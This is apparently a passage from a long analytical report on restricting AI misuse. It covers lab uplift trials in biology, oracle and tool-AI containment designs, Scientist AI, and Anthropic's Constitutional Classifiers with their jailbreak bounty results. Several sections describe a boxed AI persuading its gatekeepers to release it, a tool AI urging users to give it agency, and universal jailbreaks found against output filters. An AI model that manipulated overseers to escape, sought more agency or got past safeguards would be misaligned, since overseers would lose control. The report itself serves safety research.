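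Stated intentions are weak evidence as well. Anthropic points out that the Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could honestly answer every question about their purpose and still be helping to build a weapon.

### What a provider can do about dual use

As with surveillance, a filter can't determine a request's purpose from its wording alone. Anthropic concludes that filters should restrict access to the most dangerous material but can't separate good from harmful research in technical dual-use areas. It considers verified access, combined with keeping enough data to detect misuse, the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

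This conclusion fits the last three cases best, since nothing in the text would have justified blocking all such work. It also suits Anthropic's business, because a programme for approved scientists would let the company sell abilities it now withholds. But Weber, who doesn't sell these tools, also wants to limit them to trusted researchers. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but objected that all of this was voluntary. No US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. Inglesby said in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models.

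### Novices in a laboratory

The five cases can't show how much better the scientists did with Claude than they would have without it. Trials can measure this, but the early ones were small or involved no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. It also lists two laboratory studies from 2025 with eight and ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

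*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

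Participants worked alone, with no instruction except safety training and a short course on using AI. They had five tasks. The first tested whether they could measure small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth was to measure genetic material.

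Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. AI made no significant difference to any single task either, although 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The researchers estimated that people who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but having more people reach the middle of a procedure didn't mean that more finished it.

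Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance, to 2.6.

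The result still surprised forecasters and experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 of them to predict how many people in the AI group would finish. Their median guess was 27 percent, but only 5 percent did. Virologists, who expected 40 percent, were further off than biosecurity experts or people with a good forecasting record. After learning the result, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

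### Novices at a computer

On computer tasks, AI helped novices far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet plus several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

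Zhang and colleagues report that AI made the novices 4.16 times more accurate, a figure that is a ratio of odds. At 5 percent accuracy, a novice gets one answer right for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 raises accuracy to about 18 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

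| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Computer: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer: long virology task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The two tests with the largest gains in the table had only ten participants, none with a science background, who each answered many questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 participants had scientific training and could program. For the task in the last row, everyone received the research paper it was based on, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. This suggests that much of AI's help may have been in finding the right knowledge, although refusals by some models and a mistake in the instructions make the result less reliable.

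Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some participants must have overruled good answers or asked poor questions. Nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure of the safeguards, but a participant who didn't mention a refusal may not have asked anything the safeguards should have blocked.

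### Why good answers didn't become good experiments

A written question gives a model the relevant facts in an expert's words, but a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the reply makes sense. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have given a model more information than a beginner's description. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while the people with AI became less convinced of its help.

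Choosing the wrong materials can waste days before anyone notices, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses only one mark. Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than it would be outside the study by supplying the laboratory and materials and separating the tasks. They didn't test whether a novice could acquire what they needed without attracting attention, or combine the steps into one project.

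Another obstacle was that the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found frequent wrong advice in the trial's transcripts. Even a person with perfect technique will fail with the wrong materials, so the trial's low success rate reflects a lack of correct information as well as the difficulty of the hands-on work.

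### What newer models change

That part of the barrier is shrinking. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice and correctly answer questions from the trial that the 2025 models got wrong. Every model tested in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored 48 to 61 percent on a July 2026 edition of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, above the human experts. Models working alone averaged 41 percent in Zhang and colleagues' study, though the editions of the test may differ too much to compare exactly.

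Deciding what to do next in a real laboratory remains harder for AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though their responses to one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria follow each laboratory's actual decision, so a sensible alternative could lose points.

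None of these tests replaces another trial with people doing lab work. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the Active Site trial, counted four new leading models released while it was running. Writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, he proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, but he considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. When Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict the results of a repeat trial, the median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11 percent with 2030 models.

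### Skill or knowledge

Some scholars think these results confirm what the history of weapons programmes already suggested. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words. Some of it is held by individuals, and some only by teams that have worked together for years. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff received samples and extensive written instructions, but they still needed five years and in-person help from the original scientists to make it work. Turning a pathogen into a weapon also involves further stages that each require different expertise, and secrecy makes learning harder.

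In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera adds the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained specialists and an estimated billion dollars. The cult sprayed what it thought was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that Olvera exaggerates how delicate most laboratory work is and that the cult was unusually incompetent. The trial gives that reader some support, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task that planners had expected to depend heavily on learning from a mentor.

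The opposing argument is that people who already have the skill could gain most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts may use AI to bridge gaps between their own field and a neighbouring one. An invented example shows why they could gain more than novices. Suppose a project needs both the right design and good laboratory technique, and AI raises the chance of getting the design right from 20 to 80 percent. A novice whose technique is good enough 5 percent of the time goes from a 1 percent chance of success to 4 percent. A trained biologist whose technique is good enough 60 percent of the time goes from 12 to 48 percent. AI quadruples both chances, but it adds 3 percentage points for the novice and 36 for the biologist.

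Some evidence suggests that AI helps people who can already do the work. OpenAI had GPT-5 suggest changes to a routine laboratory method over several rounds of experiments, and the method became 79 times more efficient. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its Fable 5 model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious actor. But finishing a project takes much more than improving one method. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

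The two positions are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is probably right that a lone beginner with a chatbot remains far from a working weapon. This applies less to a trained virologist with a laboratory and colleagues, who already has much of the tacit knowledge. The scientists in Anthropic's cases were of this kind, yet the large trials recruited novices. Righetti wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now, because those will be much harder to run.

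### The four measures when the user does the work

A question-only system would have made almost no difference in the five cases, because the scientists wanted analysis, drafts and code, which Claude can supply as text. An output filter stopped the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models, but it let the poxvirus, venom and toxin work through. A stricter filter would also have blocked people looking for medicines. Verified access would have suited these cases better, since a check on the institution could have revealed the military connection at the start. It would have worked less well against a scientist with a genuine post who doesn't know what the research is for. Isolated deployment would have kept Claude from all five, but also from most of the world's biologists. The covert platform could still have sent questions to a competitor's model. The scientists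 would still have needed materials, so suppliers that check their customers could stop some dangerous projects that no AI company sees.

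## Proposals to let AI systems only answer questions

A question-only system could have slowed some of the hackers, but it would hardly have hindered the dating studio, the security services or the biologists. Its inventors wanted to protect users from the system itself, not to prevent misuse. They worried that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, might pursue its own aims.

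### The oracle in its box

*Oracle AI*, a reference page on the AI risk forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the idea at length and found that even an oracle is hard to control.

Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains the difficulty. An oracle cannot act physically, but it can persuade people through text. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this informally by playing a boxed AI against five gatekeepers. Three of them let him out, even though they would have earned $10 for keeping him in.

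Armstrong therefore suggests further controls. The operators could limit the system's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They could reset the system after each run, so that it can't carry a plan from one question to the next. They could also check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the system has replied. If 1,000 sampled answers are all correct, the operators can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the system's answers are wrong. Even then, nearly 3,000 of a million answers could be false.

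Armstrong's best argument for oracles is that people with opposed values could agree on what makes one safe. Libertarians and communists would want different things from an AI that acts on its own, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Armstrong remarks that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to a safe oracle. This makes an oracle easier to specify, but it also means that a safe oracle would answer Hitler as accurately as Gandhi. Armstrong mentions this problem only in passing, noting that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively and that some answers might themselves be dangerous.

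Bostrom warned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended would give its operator immense power. Gwern Branwen quotes this warning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Bostrom thought a great deal could depend on who decides which questions to ask, in what order, and who sees the answers. He also raised the possibility of an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts the answer would lead to catastrophe.

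### Tools that display instead of acting

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his terms, a "tool" calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the calculation to the user, while an "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Since programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in most software, he expected that they could run a very capable AI as a tool.

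*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, by a blogger who signs as Steve, summarizes Yudkowsky as replying that nobody knew how to build and run a safe oracle either. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful system without human values would be frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

In a thread under Karnofsky's essay, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one commenter imagined a medical system that got rid of a disease by writing a report so terrifying that the patient killed himself. Another answered that this system was still an agent in spirit, because it chose its words for their effect on the reader, whereas a tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether anyone could build a very capable system that kept those steps separate. Bostrom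 doubted it, because a program that searches widely enough for a solution might also find plans for acquiring more computers or keeping people from interrupting it.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the best available resources, which include the AI itself. A system that only answers questions might therefore recommend that its user let it act. For example, if someone asked it for the best way to break into 40 companies, it could tell them to connect it to a command line.

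Karnofsky's two steps have a simpler weakness against misuse, because a tool differs from an agent only in the last step, and the AI company doesn't control what users do with the text they receive.

### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) formalized the worry about manipulation mathematically. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and does whatever earns the most reward, escaping earns the maximum reward, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. They then designed two oracles, one with no incentive to give that answer and one with no way to give it.

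The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose an investor asks what profit a company will make next quarter. The oracle produces a number, and a random draw decides what happens next. Ninety-nine times in 100, say, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does the investor see the number. In the remaining case, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, no person ever sees it. An automatic program waits for the company's results, compares them with the answer and pays out a reward. The formula is

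$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where F is the true profit, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score for accuracy. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that talked the investor into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because the investor reads it only after the oracle's episode has ended. Only accuracy in the unread cases affects the reward, and since the oracle can't tell in advance which cases those will be, its best policy is to answer accurately every time.

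The score has to make honesty the best policy too. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value. A common example is

$$S(F, o) = -(F - o)^2$$

If there is a 70 percent chance that the profit will be 10 million euros and a 30 percent chance that it will be zero, the expected profit is 7 million. Answering 7 gives an average score of −21, compared with −30 for answering 10 and −25 for answering 5. The oracle would lower its average score by exaggerating or by rounding to the more likely outcome.

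The drawback of this design is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if people could read the oracle's prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when predictions went unread, but not when people could read them. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true once people had read it, but the design deliberately doesn't reward self-fulfilling predictions, because doing so would give the oracle a reason to influence events.

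The questions also need answers that a machine can check. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators must be prepared to run the trial even if the oracle's answer is erased. After an erasure, they must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then base its answer on what people would do after reading the second oracle's answer.

Readers of Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* questioned the assumption that the oracle pursues reward only within a single episode. One asked whether this assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers write the reward, so they can limit it to one episode. This determines what reward the oracle receives, but it doesn't prove that training produces a system with no longer-term aims.

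### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a fixed list, which people have checked for anything that might lead to its release. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke's longer example is a list of companies, from which the oracle picks the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

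Here |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. With 1,024 companies, picking the best earns 1, picking the worst earns 0, and picking the 103rd-ranked earns 0.9.

People read this oracle's answer before anyone scores it, so naming a company could push up its share price and make the answer come true. The design works best for questions where knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. It can also handle questions that are hard to score directly. For example, to choose a research project to fund, the operators could fund the oracle's choice alongside one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

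The reward must again depend only on the current answer, because otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Using several oracles has the same problem. If the operators trust only messages of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits to choose between 1,024 possibilities, they might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Unless they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released.

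The experiments with champion debaters lend some support to the idea behind this design, since the AI lost its lead once it had to respond about as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters. But the experiments don't show whether the same limits would work on a superintelligence.

### When the questioner is the danger

Both designs assume that the questioner means well. Suppose a secret police force asks a counterfactual oracle how many people will join a banned march on Saturday. On the rare occasions when nobody reads the answer, a camera counts the marchers, and the count determines the oracle's reward. The rest of the time, the police get an honest estimate of how many people would march if nobody saw the forecast, which they can use to plan an ambush.

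Requiring people to approve the list of answers a low-bandwidth oracle can choose from may not prevent misuse, because they check the list for messages that could persuade a reader to release the AI. They would readily approve the word "yes", which could be all a poisoner needs after asking whether a particular method would work. If users write their own lists, they can include any method they are considering.

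A limit on the length of answers does still restrict how much a misuser can learn, and information theory shows by how much. Choosing one answer from a list of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, because ten successive yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out any one of them. If a user lacks H bits of information, the minimum number of answers is

$$n \ge \frac{H}{\log_2 |L|}$$

A short program of 2,000 bytes contains 16,000 bits, so at ten bits per answer, a user who knows nothing about it beforehand needs at least 1,600 answers. That takes almost 27 hours at one answer a minute, or 80 days at 20 answers a day. Even a list of companies can convey program code if the question assigns a different string of ten bits to each company.

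Almost all users start with some knowledge, though. Programs follow the rules of their language and repeat familiar patterns, which is why ordinary software can compress them. H measures only what the user couldn't have predicted, so it shrinks as the user's knowledge grows. The table shows some illustrative cases.

| What the user already has | Missing bits | Minimum number of answers |
|---|---|---|
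| No knowledge of the program | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Enough knowledge of the language to predict three quarters of it | 4,000 | 400 |
| Everything except one passage of 40 bytes | 320 | 32 |
| A list of 1,024 candidates, one of which works | 10 | 1 |

Users can also test things between questions. A user whose program crashes, for example, learns from the crash without asking the oracle, and so needs even fewer answers.

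The last row of the table resembles the situation of a trained biologist whose experiment has failed. If there are eight plausible causes, identifying the right one takes 3 bits. The limit would delay a beginner for weeks but barely slow the expert, who is likely to be more dangerous.

This restriction would hurt honest users as much as criminals. A bookkeeper who wants a 2,000-byte program to sort invoices needs as many answers as an equally knowledgeable criminal who wants a program of the same size to steal them. A one-page explanation of 1,800 characters, stored at eight bits each, would take 1,440 answers without compression, and a student who needs it probably can't predict much of the text. A company that sold such a system would lose most of its customers before it stopped a well-informed attacker.

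### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose the most ambitious current version of the idea, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part, a world model, generates theories that could explain the data. Another uses those theories to answer questions by giving probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues want the system to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents and assist research on safer superintelligence.

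"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (Bengio et al., 2025) describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. It proposes Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence but limit the goals and affordances. Older work on oracles, systems that only answer questions, looked for ways to confine a superintelligence that had already been built. Scientist AI is meant to come out of training without preferences that would need confining.

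*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how this might work. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing, which is full of goals and deceptions. Scientist AI's training data would instead record who said what. If an author writes that a drug is safe, the data record that the author wrote this, and the system has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Its answers should then describe the drug rather than repeat what a person would say about it. The training would also never reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions, so it would have no incentive to steer events.

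They offer a mathematical bound on the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the factor by which training might accidentally raise that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C should be small, but they haven't measured either for a working system. They specify what the data labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method for doing it.

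They say the argument doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm. It also doesn't cover hostile questions designed to trick the system, or the safety of any agent that someone builds around it. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, repeats the caveat about misuse in its announcement.

The project has more money than most safety research. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that it will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a Canadian computing partnership. The chipmaker NVIDIA had already donated computing resources in July. LawZero has no product to test yet, but Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine piece, reports that it plans to show its first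 working products in 2027.

Scientist AI will first be used to monitor agents such as Claude and Gemini, estimate the chance that an action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. It might prevent more misuse this way than by only answering questions, because it could stop an agent in the middle of an attack. But it would then safeguard other companies' agents instead of replacing them.

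### Turning answers into actions

Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 how a bad actor could turn their system into an agent. The person asks the system how to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The system still only answers questions, but the person supplies the goal and the means to act on the world, both of which Bengio's team wants to leave out of the system.

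The user can also automate these steps with a home-made wrapper. It runs on the user's own computer, so an AI company can't remove it. The company can only make the wrapper harder to connect, by offering no API and by blocking accounts that ask questions faster than anyone could type. Even then, a determined user could have software operate the chat window at a human pace.

An answer can be a complete program that, once someone runs it, acts at full speed without further answers from the model. This helps explain why Anthropic found no clear difference in risk between banned users of the chat window and banned users of agents.

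### Why agents keep winning

Even if the restriction worked, companies would have strong reasons to abandon it. Branwen argues that users want results more than advice. A driver wants to be at the destination, and an investor wants the profit, so a system that delivers the result will sell better than one that explains how to get it.

People also slow the system down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if people account for a share h of the time a job takes, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole job by no more than

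$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{h}$$

If a human supervisor takes up half the time in a share-trading system, better software can at most double its speed. As the software improves, replacing the person becomes more profitable. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans once improved the computer's play, but by around 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

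Branwen's less obvious claim is that agents will also be better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to look at, run an experiment or spend longer on a hard problem learns more than one that passively receives data. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also do everything a tool does, because it can choose not to act. Bengio and colleagues dispute part of this. They think a system can design good experiments by predicting their results, without being an agent. Only a working Scientist AI that competes with the best agents would settle the disagreement.

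The market has so far developed as Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says the leading companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

Steve replied that competition is a problem for every safety measure, because there will always be a more powerful and less safe alternative. He argued that society will have to forbid something at some point, and that "only output pixels onto a screen" is a clearer rule than "act, but not too much". An outside auditor would have some chance of checking whether a system follows the pixels-only rule, and turning an oracle into an agent might take more technical work than removing the restraints from an agent. He wrote with low confidence, and added in 2022 that the post no longer reflected his thinking.

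The reply is more convincing for a careless company than for a malicious customer. An auditor can confirm that a product only displays text, but can't see what millions of customers have connected to it. Today's language models are also easy to connect, since a basic wrapper is a small piece of software. Commenters added that a person nominally overseeing the system may approve whatever it suggests, and that a company under pressure will argue that the ban doesn't cover its next upgrade.

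### What the restriction still achieves

A criminal limited to a question-only system could carry out far fewer break-ins than one with agents. Suppose a break-in takes 600 commands, the model needs five seconds to produce each one, and a person needs another 30 seconds to copy it, run it and paste back the result. An agent would finish in 50 minutes, while the person would need almost six hours, seven times as long. One person might also supervise ten agents at once but can copy commands for only one break-in at a time, so the number of break-ins per day would fall by a factor of 70. The relative slowdown grows as models get faster, because the person's part would still take five hours even if the model responded instantly.

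An attacker can reduce the handicap by asking for scripts that each carry out many commands. The attacker then has to step in only when the model must look at a result and decide what to do next. If 20 scripts do the work of the 600 commands, the copying takes ten minutes. The restriction therefore best protects unfamiliar systems, where an intruder keeps running into surprises, and offers little protection against attacks that go the same way every time.

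Needing people also makes a criminal operation more fragile. Someone who wants to attack 100 companies by hand has to hire helpers, and each of them can make mistakes, demand a share, lose their nerve or talk to the police. Without an agent, the spies behind GTG-1002 would have needed many more people, and a state can afford to hire them more easily than a lone activist can.

The remaining advantage is the record of questions. An agent's log can run to thousands of commands, most of them routine, whereas questions that a person has typed are fewer and often reveal more about the purpose. Reviewers could read a random sample of them, much as Armstrong proposed to do with answers. If they read one question in 100, their chance of seeing at least one of a user's n questions is

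$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If reviewers read a random 1 percent of questions, they are practically certain to see at least one from a user who needs 1,600 answers. The chance is about 28 percent for a user who needs 32 answers and 1 percent for a user who needs only one. A limit on answer length and a review of questions therefore reinforce each other, because the limit makes people ask more questions. But reviewers also have to recognise a dangerous question, and a biologist's one question about a failed experiment may look entirely innocent.

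## Filters that block dangerous answers

No company can pay people to read every question its customers ask, so software does most of the reviewing. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and several add an output filter as a second check. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company developed mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

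### From a list of rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that starts as a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, permitted uses include explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, while forbidden uses include obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted examples are essential because a filter that has seen only dangerous chemistry may treat all chemistry as dangerous.

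A filter learns from labelled examples, and Sharma and colleagues had AI models write most of them. A model without safety training wrote requests in every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating and rewording these, had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless material from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate a new training set.

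The first version used two filters, one for the request and one for the answer. The second filter checked the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time as the model wrote it, because users see the text as it appears and a check at the end would come too late. It kept estimating the chance that the finished answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold.

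Each filter caught things the other missed. On a sample of requests from people trying to break the system, a model with ordinary safety training gave a harmful answer 14 percent of the time. Adding the request filter reduced this to 2 percent, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5 percent.

### The tests of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 took an active part. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. They had ten forbidden questions to try and could earn up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks (the best estimate is 4,720), nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful tester got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to six of the questions, across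 all their attempts.

But this version also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers built a more permissive version and ran automated tests on it using chemical weapons questions. It cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. The evidence that a filter can withstand determined people therefore comes from a different version than the evidence that one is usable. The 0.38 percent figure is rough, since it represents about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

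The first generation was not unbreakable. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a participant in a bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This worked better but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they added a lighter filter that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the main filter. The lighter filter can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

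In the final version, the cheap filter is a probe, a short calculation on the numbers inside the guarded model while it writes:

$$p = \sigma(W \cdot \psi + b)$$

Here ψ is the list of the model's internal values at that moment, W holds a weight for each value, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Training determines W and b. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute ψ anyway. In one illustration, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

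The probe passes 5.5 percent of traffic to the second filter. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, with slightly more weight on the probe:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \times z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \times z_{\text{filter}}$$

The probe and the separate filter work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

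| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (old = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then combined score | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

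Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They needed 30 hours to find its one serious weakness, and they found no universal jailbreak.

The reduction in computing is the best-supported result. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1 percent, down from 23.7 percent, which makes it practical to filter everything. Anthropic also reports an 87 percent drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 percent figure comes from a different filter and a small sample. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, refusals fell by only about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

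The gain in strength is less certain than the table suggests. If the final version were as weak as the oldest one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none by luck. A bounty programme may also miss weaknesses that specialists can find. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table.

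### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) nevertheless shows a more encouraging trend. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to get dangerous biological answers from the first and more than seven hours for the second, and they expect a novice would take far longer.

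This progress was uneven. The institute found that companies block dangerous answers about biology much better than those about most other subjects, and that basic, widely known attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. A model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute thinks the strength of a defence depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

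Later results don't continue the upward trend. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks.

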